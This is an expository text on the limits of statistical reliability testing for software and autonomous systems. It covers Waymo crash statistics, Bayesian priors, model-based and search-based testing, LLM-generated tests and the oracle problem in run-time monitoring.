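In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

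Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is a *reliability growth model*, which fits a trend to the failures that appear as programmers remove faults and extends it into the future. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the five other programs in the experiment, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

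Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth removing. In tests of a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

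Another way to try to avoid very long tests is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. For highly reliable versions, testers would have to measure the rate of coinciding failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

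Butler and Finelli assume that each input is an independent trial with the same probability of failure. If that probability changed during a mission, they note, testers would need even more data. The one exception to their conclusion is a system that needs only one input a day and that testers can run on each input in a tenth of a second, which could reach the target after 1.3 years of testing. But they expect few real-time systems to qualify, because a slow system usually also takes longer to compute and check each answer.

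Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, that the tests resemble real use, and that the observer starts with no knowledge of the rate. The probability of surviving another t hours is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving the system even odds of lasting another billion. The formula also gives a 5% probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/t₀, which agrees with the rule of three. Its easiest assumption to dispute is that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the system, since engineers usually know something about what they have built.

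The aviation guidelines quoted by Littlewood and Strigini set no numerical target for software errors, because no method could confirm one with enough confidence. By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard also warns that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

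### Driverless miles

Cars are driven for far longer than anyone could test an aircraft control system, and people already accept a measurable rate of crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove they are at least as safe as American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

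This only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Suppose that they are 20% better, and that the testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The distance is then:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ)]²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ the lower rate of the cars. The two constants set the 95% confidence and the 80% chance of detection. The result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles, because the required distance grows with the inverse square of the difference. More frequent events need much less driving: 161 million miles to show 20% fewer reported injuries, and 65 million for reported crashes.

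These estimates are optimistic because the human rate is also uncertain. Deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because manufacturers made cars safer. Many minor crashes also go unreported.

At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now reports about 221 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Over that distance, it reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a difference of 47 crashes. That works out to about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones, a gap too large to attribute to luck. For crashes that caused any injury, EVwire, a trade newsletter, reports a reduction of 82%, or 707 crashes.

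Earlier comparisons also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles reported 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The totals for 221 million miles come from Waymo itself.

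These miles support the claim that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but they do not yet support the same claim about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, people would cause about 2.4 deaths in 221 million miles, and a driver no better than average would have a 9% chance of causing none. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so its total probably passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. That distance is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever was to blame. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. A proper comparison would also need a death rate for the same kinds of streets, which may differ considerably from the national average.

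Waymo's safety record in Atlanta shows how little a small sample proves. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

The results also do not extend to other places or companies. Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets, so it cannot support claims about motorways. Other operators must report their crashes but do not have to report their mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* says it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

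Driverless miles are operating experience rather than tests, since nobody chose the situations. The same arithmetic applies to both, and not choosing the situations is an advantage here, because the cars meet each kind of situation as often as it occurs in their real work.

### When the calculation fails

Generated tests usually lack that advantage. A system's *operational profile* is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use, and the rule of three gives a valid upper limit on the real failure rate only if the tests match that profile. Suppose that 1% of the requests to FooZon, the imaginary online shop, are refunds and one refund in ten fails, so one request in 1,000 fails. If the shop tests 30,000 purchases and no refunds, every test may pass, and the rule would then put the failure rate below one in 10,000.

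The remedy is to test each kind of request separately and weight the results by how often that kind occurs. Thirty test refunds would have had a 96% chance of exposing the fault. Weighting also lets testers try rare but dangerous situations more often than they occur, without distorting the overall estimate. ART distributes its tests by users' priorities, not by how often requests occur, so a long run of passes does not translate directly into a failure rate.

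A profile is specific to a place and a group of users. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Simulation has the same problem. Sifakis remarks that ten billion simulated miles provide little evidence about a real car until someone shows how the simulated conditions relate to real ones.

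Tests can also depend on one another. A car's camera may record 36,000 images in an hour, but if every 100 consecutive images show nearly the same scene and pass or fail together, the hour provides only 360 independent tests. Running many copies of a program for a short time can similarly miss failures that take longer to develop. If a program slowly fills its memory and crashes after 30 days, 10,000 copies that each run for one day will accumulate 27 years of operation without crashing.

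Frequent updates limit how much running tests can prove, at least for the systems that most need run-time testing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list post by Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but stresses that it assumes neither the car nor the way it is used changes. An update breaks the first assumption. If FooZon handles 100,000 requests a day and releases a new version every week, each version handles at most 700,000 requests. Even if all of them succeed, they can only show that that version's failure rate is below about one in 233,000.

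The same limit applies to cars. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have one serious crash every 4.4 million miles, so 13 million miles without one would be enough to show that a new version is no worse. The fleet covers that distance in a little over three weeks. The 275 million miles needed to run the same test for deaths would take more than a year, and by then the company may well have changed the software.

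Even repairing a fault weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the corrected program is a new one that has not yet passed any. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that in some large, old systems a further repair was as likely to do harm as good. A system that learns continuously is the extreme case, because each test may run on a slightly different version. Discarding all the earlier results would be too severe, but somebody has to justify how much of them still applies.

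### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian statistics offers a way to express that judgement. An engineer states a *prior*, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before the new tests, and then updates it with the results. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers describe the prior. They act roughly like a count of earlier failures, a, and the hours in which these occurred, b. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

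[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

Suppose a medical pump's previous software ran for 90,000 hours without failing. The engineers study the changes in the new version and decide to count a tenth of those hours. Starting from ignorance (a = 1, b = 0), this gives a = 1 and b = 9,000. They then test the new version for 1,000 hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another 1,000 hours is 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

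Nearly all of the 91% confidence comes from the engineers' decision to count a tenth of the old hours. That earlier evidence would give 90% without the tests, while the tests would give only 50% without it. If the engineers had counted only a hundredth of the old hours, the result would be 66%. The tests matter more when they go badly, since one failure in those 1,000 hours would reduce the 91% to 83%.

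A claim of ultra-high reliability depends almost entirely on what the engineers believed before testing. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a system has even odds of surviving a million hours, they would have to believe beforehand that it had even odds of surviving 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify such a belief. If a company has used the same process for ten products and all ten were good enough, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target.

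*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how an expert's doubts about a low estimated failure rate can also matter more than the estimate itself. For example, an expert might be 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but have no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case it would then always fail, so the expert cannot rule out a failure probability of about 1% on the next demand. A few tests would rule out a system that always fails, but it would take thousands to rule out one that fails once in 1,000 demands.

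Bayesian methods are thus most useful for moderate targets, where earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed but not replace it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more favourable to numerical claims, arguing that they are possible in at least one meaningful case. He warns that engineers may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard, but he does not expect quantification to be practical for every system.

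### Systems without a sampling method

Sifakis argues that a sound test method needs a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests explores the behaviour in question, and that two equally thorough sets should give similar results. Otherwise the verdict depends on who chose the tests, and more test time would not remove that problem. Neural networks can violate this condition through *adversarial examples*, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network classifies them wrongly.

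He then compares the evidence available for different systems. He considers it conclusive for a flight controller with a mathematical model. For a vaccine it is statistical, because researchers know how to draw a representative sample of a population. Tests of image classifiers and simulated self-driving cars might also provide statistical evidence, but nobody has worked out how to sample images or traffic situations representatively. He sees no objective evidence for ChatGPT, since no precise rule defines a correct answer and the people who judge the answers use subjective criteria.

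"Conclusive" seems too strong for the flight controller because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Sifakis's objection to driving tests is convincing for invented scenarios but weaker for a fleet in service, where the sample comes from real traffic. For language models, much depends on the task. Sifakis makes an exception for parts of language with a rigorous meaning, and a request to extract the total from an invoice has an answer that can be checked, even if a request for advice does not.

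### Claims within reach

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) requires any claim of dependability to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A claim based on run-time testing must therefore state the version, the kind of input, the conditions of use and the failures that the oracle can detect. If the oracle detects only half of the failures, it takes twice as many passes to support the same claim.

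Tests can most easily prove that a fault exists, because one reproducible failure is enough. They can also confirm that a particular function currently works, such as the thermostat's command to heat at 15 °C, but only under the conditions tested.

Testing can realistically establish an upper limit on the failure rate as low as about one in 10,000, or one in a million where tests are cheap and the software stays unchanged for long enough. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that science can justify "relatively modest", but they can still be useful. British guidelines for nuclear power, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, never assumed that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

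We can also use the rule of three to estimate how quickly regular tests will detect a new fault. Suppose a system receives one varied test a minute. If an update makes it fail on 1% of inputs, the tests have a 95% chance of detecting the fault within five hours. Reaching the same chance takes three weeks for a fault that affects one input in 10,000, and nearly six years for one that affects one in a million. Run-time testing is therefore much better at detecting a bad update than at showing that an update is reliable.

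If even a moderate claim would take too long to establish before release, a builder can limit what the system may do while evidence accumulates. Porter and colleagues recommend this for military systems and compare it to the training of doctors. The system starts with its least risky function, under supervision, and records what it would have done in riskier situations. As it proves competent, people extend its permissions and supervise it less.

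## Other ways to create and choose tests during operation

ART makes new test cases by varying and combining old ones. Test cases can also come from a model of the system, from situations that arise in use, from a search for failures, or from another AI system. In practice, these methods differ in what somebody has to supply beforehand, which may be a detailed model, a monitor, a simulator or a filter for bad tests.

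### Following a model on the fly

A test script fixes its inputs in advance, so it works poorly for a system that may respond correctly in several ways. *On-the-fly testing* chooses each input after receiving the previous response. It needs a model of the system's states, the events that move the system between them, and any time limits.

Many researchers call this method "online testing", which gives that term a third meaning. *Self-adaptive Testing in the Field* (Silva, Bertolino and Pelliccione, 2022) reviewed research on tests in operation and rejected 20 of its last 36 candidate papers. Many of the rejected papers used "online" only to mean that one result determines the next test.

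The tester usually cannot see which state the system is in, so it keeps a list of all the possible ones:

1. Start with every state that the model allows at the beginning.
2. Choose an input that the model allows, or wait.
3. Record the response and its time. Silence counts as a response.
4. For each state on the list, work out which states the model allows after this input and response. These form the new list.
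5. If the new list is empty, report a failure. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose a thermostat reads its sensor once a minute and sends any command within five seconds of a reading, but the tester cannot see when the readings happen. The room is warm and the boiler is off. The tester supplies a false temperature of 15 °C for 20 seconds, then returns it to 21 °C. If no command has arrived by 20 seconds, the thermostat may have just read 15 °C and be about to respond, or it may not have read the sensor yet. A command to heat at 23 seconds would show that it had read 15 °C. If nothing has arrived by 25 seconds, the thermostat cannot have read the low temperature and should leave the boiler off. A script that always required heating after 15 °C would wrongly report a failure at this point. If a command to heat then arrived at 40 seconds, the test would fail because no possible state of the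 thermostat would allow that command.

Jan Tretmans's theory of conformance testing, which the tool TorX implements, states the condition that such a tester checks:

out(system after σ) ⊆ out(model after σ)

Here σ is any sequence of inputs and responses that the model allows, and "out" is the set of responses that can follow it. Every response the system gives must be one that the model permits, but the system does not have to show all of them.

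TorX works with the order of events but does not treat time systematically. Mikučionis (2010), in *Online Testing of Real-time Systems*, extended the theory to timed systems and built a testing tool on UPPAAL, a *model checker* (a program that explores a model's states to check whether a property holds). Because time is continuous, a timed model can have infinitely many states. For example, a command might be due in 3.1 seconds, or 3.11, and so on. UPPAAL groups such states together, for example as "a command is due within five seconds".

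Generating tests on the fly also saves storage, because nobody has to write out and keep the possible input sequences beforehand. Mikučionis's method also lets testers describe the system's surroundings in a separate model, so that a verdict depends only on conditions the system is supposed to handle.

Mikučionis tried the tool on a refrigeration controller made by Danfoss and found undocumented behaviour. An empty list of states shows that the system does not match the model, but an engineer has to find out whether the system or the model is wrong.

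In this set-up the tester imitates the system's surroundings and supplies all the inputs. A live system also receives inputs from real users. The tester can include these when it updates its list, but if it misses one, it may report failures that never happened. The tester must also finish each update before the next event, which limits how complicated the model can be.

### What a complete test suite guarantees

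In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) combine on-the-fly tests of a whole vehicle with complete test suites for its software modules. They call a test suite *complete* if every correct program passes all of its tests and every faulty program fails at least one. This is compatible with the rule that a series of tests is only a sample, because that rule applies to black boxes and Eder and colleagues assume that testers can analyse the source code.

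Their example is the controller of a driverless freight train. Ten times a second, it decides whether to accelerate, coast or brake. The decision depends on the train's speed and position, the confidence of its position sensors, the distance it has permission to travel, and any obstacle on the track. They construct the tests in four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into classes that the model treats alike. The controller has 28. One of them contains every case in which the train exceeds its maximum speed on a clear track, far from its destination and sure of its position.
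2. Reduce the model to a small machine that takes these classes as its inputs. It has six states.
3. Try every class in every state, then add inputs that reveal which state the program has reached. The 168 combinations of class and state lead to about 600 tests.
4. Replace each class with one actual set of values.

One test switches on a stationary train that has no permission to move and checks that it does not accelerate. The test then grants permission to travel 10,000 metres and checks that the train accelerates. No test has more than four steps, so even at the controller's normal pace of ten decisions a second, the whole suite would take at most four minutes. Engineers could easily repeat it on a copy of the software after every update.

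The guarantee depends on the program having no more states than the model and using the same conditions to tell inputs apart. Engineers can check both assumptions by *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. For example, the program for the thermostat that works at 15 °C and 17 °C but fails at 16 °C would contain a condition that singles out 16 °C, and the analysis would reveal it.

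Without the code, testers would have to assume an upper limit on the number of hidden states, and the test suite grows exponentially with that limit. In the worst case, standard methods multiply the number of tests by the number of input classes for each hidden state allowed. A suite of 600 tests could grow to about 17,000 with one hidden state and to 470,000 with two.

Completeness is also relative to the model. If the model mistakenly allows the train to accelerate towards an obstacle, a program that does the same will pass every test. Eder and colleagues therefore recommend another suite derived from the written requirements. Passing both would show that the module's code is logically correct, but not that it works with the train's sensors, brakes and computer.

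A realistic test of the whole train has to follow a journey to its end and obey the laws of motion. Joining module tests together doesn't achieve this, because they reach each state by the shortest route, even if the train has to appear suddenly at its destination, and then reset the controller. Eder and colleagues propose a tree of realistic journeys, which software can derive partly from the module models. Experts still have to remove implausible branches and decide where a journey may end.

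Software agents then run many journeys in parallel, some in cloud simulations and some on a real train. A coordinating agent tracks which transitions between states the tests have covered and sends other agents to cover the missing ones, adding new branches to the tree as needed. The real train should cover every transition in normal operation, while rare combinations, such as a sudden jump in the measured position, can be left to the module tests. Even so, testers need equipment that falsifies sensor readings, and perhaps remote-controlled vehicles as obstacles.

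The module part of this proposal relies on established proofs. Eder and colleagues left detailed evaluation of the whole approach for future work, and they exclude neural networks and systems too complex to model comprehensively. For run-time testing, the method is therefore most useful for the simple controllers that surround a learning system, such as the program that determines whether to brake, and of little use for the network that recognises the obstacle.

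### Tests that adapt to the running system

When a system or its surroundings change, a stored test may no longer have the right input or expected response. Silva and colleagues use the term *self-adaptive testing in the field* for tests that adjust themselves to needs and contexts that arise during operation. Their 2022 review found 16 studies, 11 of which dealt with systems that reconfigure themselves. Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino raised the total to 19 in an extended version, *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field*.

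One of these methods tests mobile apps, whose settings can combine in far too many ways to test beforehand. A monitor on the phone checks for untested combinations, and when it finds one, the phone runs the tests in a separate user profile. The method's developers found the monitoring overhead negligible or imperceptible to users, but a person is still needed when an unknown configuration appears.

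Another method stores test templates instead of finished tests. Each template consists of a precondition, a set of inputs and an oracle that works in many contexts. For FooZon, the precondition might be a basket with goods from two warehouses and a discount code. When a customer fills such a basket, the testing system adds the basket's details to the template and runs the test on an isolated copy of the shop. The tester doesn't have to guess which combinations customers will create.

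A method for microservices, the small separate programs that make up many web applications, keeps the proportions of tests realistic by updating the operational profile from actual use and choosing tests to match. If refunds rise from 1% to 5% of FooZon's requests, they would also rise to 5% of its tests, and the shop could estimate its reliability from the results. One expert told Silva and colleagues that testing a microservice directly can expose faults that other components hide when tests go through the application's public interface.

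Erik Fredericks and Betty Cheng worked with Byron DeVries to develop Veritas, which changes the values in tests while the system runs. They tried it on a smart vacuum cleaner. Veritas uses *utility functions*, formulas that score how well the system is meeting its requirements, to decide whether a test still suits the situation. An evolutionary algorithm then makes small changes to the test.

Suppose a test expects the vacuum cleaner to clean a room in 20 minutes, but someone has laid a thick carpet and cleaning now takes 26. If the floor is clean and the battery has enough charge, the utility score stays high and the test is probably out of date, so the algorithm can try a limit of 25 minutes, then 27, and keep the value that fits. If dirt remains, the score falls, and the test more likely failed because of a fault in the machine.

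However, a test may adapt to a fault. A worn brush could also lengthen the job from 20 to 26 minutes, and if the utility function measures only dirt and battery charge, the test will accept the delay as normal. The method is therefore only as reliable as its utility functions. Developers should also set hard limits for requirements that must never adapt, such as a safe distance from the stairs.

In a later experiment, Fredericks and Cheng let the test plan adapt, not only the individual tests. Silva and colleagues report that this had little effect on memory use but considerably lengthened the system's execution time. Researchers reported measurements of impact or cost for only five of the 15 methods that the 2022 review classified in detail.

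The extended review also shows that adaptation is limited. Of the 18 methods it classified, nine need human involvement and only one adapts the oracle. All 18 follow adaptation rules that developers set in advance, so none can detect on its own that its strategy has stopped working. The methods are research proposals rather than established products, and Silva and colleagues describe the whole subject as immature.

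### Searching for failures

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. *Search-based testing* gives each run a score for how close it came to breaking a requirement, and then changes the inputs in whichever direction lowers the score. The algorithm is simple:

1. Run a test and calculate its score.
2. Change one or more inputs slightly and run the new tests.
3. Keep the test with the lowest score and repeat from there.
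4. Stop when a score falls below zero, which means that the system broke the requirement, or when the time runs out.

Suppose a car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The score is the distance left between them when the car has stopped:

score = d − (0.5v + v² / 2a)

where d is the distance at which the pedestrian appears, v the car's speed in metres per second, a its braking deceleration, and 0.5 the reaction time in seconds. The search begins at 36 km/h on a dry road (a = 8 m/s²), with the pedestrian 40 metres away. The car stops with 28.8 metres to spare.

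In each round the search tries three changes: increasing the car's speed by 18 km/h, reducing its deceleration by 1 m/s² to represent a more slippery road, and placing the pedestrian 6 metres closer. The car never drives faster than 72 km/h.

| Round | Faster | More slippery | Pedestrian closer | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 m | 27.9 m | 22.8 m | 54 km/h |
| 2 | 5.0 m | 16.4 m | 12.4 m | 72 km/h |
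| 3 | at the limit | 1.4 m | −1.0 m | 34 m away |

After nine runs, the search has found a collision at 72 km/h with the pedestrian 34 metres away. With only three inputs, testers could try every combination, but guiding the search matters much more when there are many inputs.

The search needs a score that changes gradually. If the test reported only "collision" or "no collision", the first eight runs would look the same and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing the next test. The search can also get stuck when a failure requires two conditions together. For example, a camera might fail only when the sun is low and a white lorry crosses the road, so either condition alone leaves the score unchanged. Evolutionary algorithms reduce this problem by keeping many different tests and combining their inputs, but they need many more runs.

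These tests do not reveal how often the system fails in use, because the search deliberately seeks out bad conditions.

Search usually needs a simulator because it may take thousands of runs from exactly the same starting position, and testers cannot control the weather or traffic on a public road. The algorithm also looks for collisions, so running it on a live car could hurt someone. During operation, engineers can instead record the conditions the fleet encounters, start searches from them in a simulator, and confirm the most important failures on a closed track with a dummy.

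Some software needs no simulator. FooZon could use a duplicate of its shop to search for the orders that take longest to process, because the duplicate runs the real code and a slow test order harms nobody. But search is rare in research on adaptive field tests. Only two of the 19 studies in the extended review used an evolutionary method, and both came from Fredericks and Cheng's group.

### AI systems as testers

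In *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems by Shepherding a Swarm of Watchdog Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2018), Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley proposed using other AI systems as testers. They argued that a system that keeps learning needs testing throughout its life, and that people cannot keep up with many such systems. Watchdog agents would run the tests, while humans guided the watchdogs as a group. The paper proposed an architecture but did not try it on a deployed system, and it did not solve the problem that a watchdog that learns can also go wrong.

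Heck and colleagues had already suggested a partial answer in 2016, for systems of independent agents that test one another. As Silva and colleagues explain, a faulty agent may wrongly report a healthy one, so the system records a malfunction only after several agents have reported it. Suppose ten agents test a healthy component and each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a fault. There is a 40% chance that at least one will do so, but only about a 1% chance that three or more will. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, but ten copies of the same AI model would probably misinterpret the same requirement and reach the same wrong verdict. Similarly, programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

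Large language models have since made it much easier to generate tests. A developer can give a model some source code, a written requirement or a log from the running system, and ask for test cases. The model supplies both an input and an expected response, which most other generators cannot do without a formal specification. It can also use names and comments. Given the sentence "orders over €50 ship free", it might suggest testing orders of €49.99, €50.00 and €50.01.

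The expected response may be wrong, though. If the model gives free shipping as the expected response at exactly €50.00, the test will fail on a shop that correctly charges for shipping at that amount. *Governance Controls for AI-Generated Test Artifacts in Autonomous Software Testing* (Bajaj and Khetan, 2026) lists other common defects, including scripts that do not run, duplicated tests and unsafe test code. Unsafe code is especially serious during operation, because a careless clean-up step could delete real orders.

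A typical filter discards a new test if it does not compile or gives inconsistent results over several runs. It may then plant a small fault in a copy of the program and keep only the tests that detect it. Many filters also discard tests that fail on the current version. This removes most tests with wrong expectations, but also every test that has found a real fault in that version. The remaining tests can detect later changes in behaviour, but they pass despite any existing faults and may fail when one is corrected. Somebody has to examine the failing tests to find existing faults.

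Examining the failures can take more work than generating the tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tests, of which 20 reveal real faults and 80 fail because they expect the wrong response. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on each failure needs 25 hours to find the 20 faults, and spends 20 of those hours on false failures. If the model writes another 1,000 tests every night, a small team could not keep up. A useful evaluation would therefore state how many distinct faults the tests found, what share of the failures were false, and how much computing and human time it took to find each fault.

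Bajaj and Khetan tried their filtering framework on collections of software defects, including Defects4J, a set of real faults in Java programs. They report 96.5% reliability for the generated material and an 89.6% reduction in "governance-related risks". The framework combines several scores with weights that its designers choose, so these percentages do not translate into faults found or hours saved. They are weak support for letting a language model test a live system without supervision.

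Giving a language model a narrower task seems safer. E-Test, for example, uses one only to select situations worth testing. If the model chooses poorly, it wastes a test but cannot damage an order.

### When to run the tests

All of these methods need something to start them. In their extended review, Silva and colleagues recorded what triggers the tests, or their adaptation, in the studies they covered. A study can appear in several rows.

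| Trigger | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A change or event in the system or its surroundings | 11 |
| A policy that somebody has defined | 5 |
| A request from a person or another program | 5 |
| A change in how people use the system | 2 |
| A fixed interval | 1 |

Changes are probably the most common trigger for tests because the researchers mostly studied systems that reconfigure themselves. Testing after a change also makes good use of limited resources. If an update affects three components out of 100, the tests can concentrate on those three and whatever depends on them. One framework for distributed systems works this way, and its developers found the extra time and memory tolerable as long as changes were infrequent. A system that learns from every interaction changes constantly, so its developers would have to group many small changes and test after each group.

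A trigger of this kind fails if nobody notices the change. A payment company may alter its service without telling FooZon, or a sensor may slowly lose accuracy. Scheduled tests run even when nobody has noticed a change, so they limit how long a detectable fault can remain hidden. If FooZon tests refunds every 24 hours and the refund function breaks completely at a random moment, the tests will detect the failure after 12 hours on average. Hourly tests would reduce this to 30 minutes, but FooZon would have to run 24 times as many tests, most of which would only confirm that nothing has changed.

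A system can also start a test when it receives an unusual input, since earlier tests may have missed that situation. The app method that waits for an untested combination of settings uses this trigger, which can find faults that scheduled tests and tests after updates would miss. It requires a monitor and a definition of "unusual". If the definition is too broad, the system will test all the time, and an attacker could slow it down by sending strange requests. The tests may also start at a bad moment. A car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle needs its computing power to avoid it, so it should record the situation and test it later.

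Testing a system while it is idle disturbs users least, and testing a parked car is safer than testing a moving one. But an idle system behaves differently from a busy one, so tests at four in the morning are unlikely to reveal that FooZon's payment service fails when 5,000 customers use it at once. Low use can also be a reason to test. Metzger and colleagues (2012), whose method the reviews describe, monitor the services that an application depends on and test a service only when its usage falls below a set level. Ordinary traffic then no longer provides enough data to predict failures, so the tests supply more.

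A builder can combine these triggers, for example by using one event to request a test and another to determine when it runs. FooZon might test the affected components after each release, run a fixed set of tests every night, and save unusual orders to test during a quiet hour. Urgent tests would also need a deadline, because the shop may not have a quiet hour for weeks in December.

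## Deciding whether a response was right

A program can generate a test for FooZon in a millisecond, such as a basket of nine items, two discount codes and a delivery address in Norway. Working out what the total should be is much harder, a difficulty testers call the *oracle problem*. A program that always calculated the right total would be a correct version of the shop's own pricing code, and FooZon could use it to run the shop. For a network that steers a car, there is no single right answer, because several steering angles may be safe on the same bend.

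Before release, people can agree on the expected responses for a few hundred tests, but they can't do this for tests that a system creates every minute. Builders therefore use other checks, and failing some of these is stronger evidence of a fault than failing others. A car that breaks a precise rule on safe distance has a fault, provided that the rule and the measurements are correct, but a car whose camera records an unusual image may still be driving well.

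### Rules checked on a trace

Suppose a car should keep at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front. Other drivers sometimes cut in, so a rule against every shorter gap would blame the car for their behaviour. A fairer rule gives it two seconds to recover:

□ ◇[0,2] (d ≥ 20)

Here d is the gap in metres, □ means "at every moment", and ◇[0,2] means "at some point within the next two seconds". A language with such operators is called a *temporal logic*. A monitor can evaluate the rule on any trace, whatever input produced it.

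It can also calculate a *margin*, which measures how far the trace is from breaking the rule. "At some point" becomes a maximum and "at every moment" a minimum:

margin = the minimum, over all moments, of the maximum of (d − 20) in the next two seconds

Five readings, taken one second apart, show how this works.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Gap − 20 | Maximum in the next 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 6 | 6 |
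| 1 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | −6 | at least 1 |
| 4 | 21 | 1 | at least 1 |

Later readings could only raise the last two values, so the margin is 1 metre and the car passes. If the final gap had been 18 metres, the maximum at two seconds would have been −2, and the car would have failed by 2 metres. A margin is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because engineers can see it shrink from week to week before anything fails. It can also be the score in search-based testing.

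However, the pass in this example is probably wrong. If the gap changed steadily between readings, it fell below 20 metres at 1.4 seconds and recovered at about 3.9 seconds, so the car was too close for almost two and a half seconds. The time between a monitor's readings has to be much shorter than the deadlines it checks.

Some properties can never be settled on a finite run. One reading of 4 metres refutes "the gap never falls below 5 metres", but no drive is long enough to confirm it. Arrival confirms "the car eventually reaches its destination", but a car that has not arrived may still do so. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute "whenever the gap is too short, the car eventually restores it", because the car may yet restore the present gap and may fail to restore the next one. Monitors therefore need a third verdict, "undecided". Engineers can usually make a property of this last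 kind refutable by adding a deadline. For example, FooZon can replace "every paid order is eventually shipped" with "every paid order is shipped within five days".

A well-written rule still covers only what its writers thought of. For example, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies the distance rule, because the rule doesn't require the car to drive. The monitor's readings also usually come from the car's own sensors, so if the radar measures 24 metres when the gap is 14, the monitor will wrongly report that the car kept its distance.

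### Metamorphic relations

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. *DeepEvolution* (2019) gives the example sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program returns the same value for 0.7 and π − 0.7. This check is only a partial oracle, because a program that returns zero for every input would also pass.

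Online shops have many relations of this kind. Reversing the order of the items in a basket should not change the total, and adding a filter to a search should never produce more results. Both relations are strict and easy to check on a copy of the shop, and they apply to any basket or search a customer creates.

Relations for images are less strict. A dog photo rotated by five degrees should still receive the label "dog", but rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Someone has to decide how large a change the relation allows.

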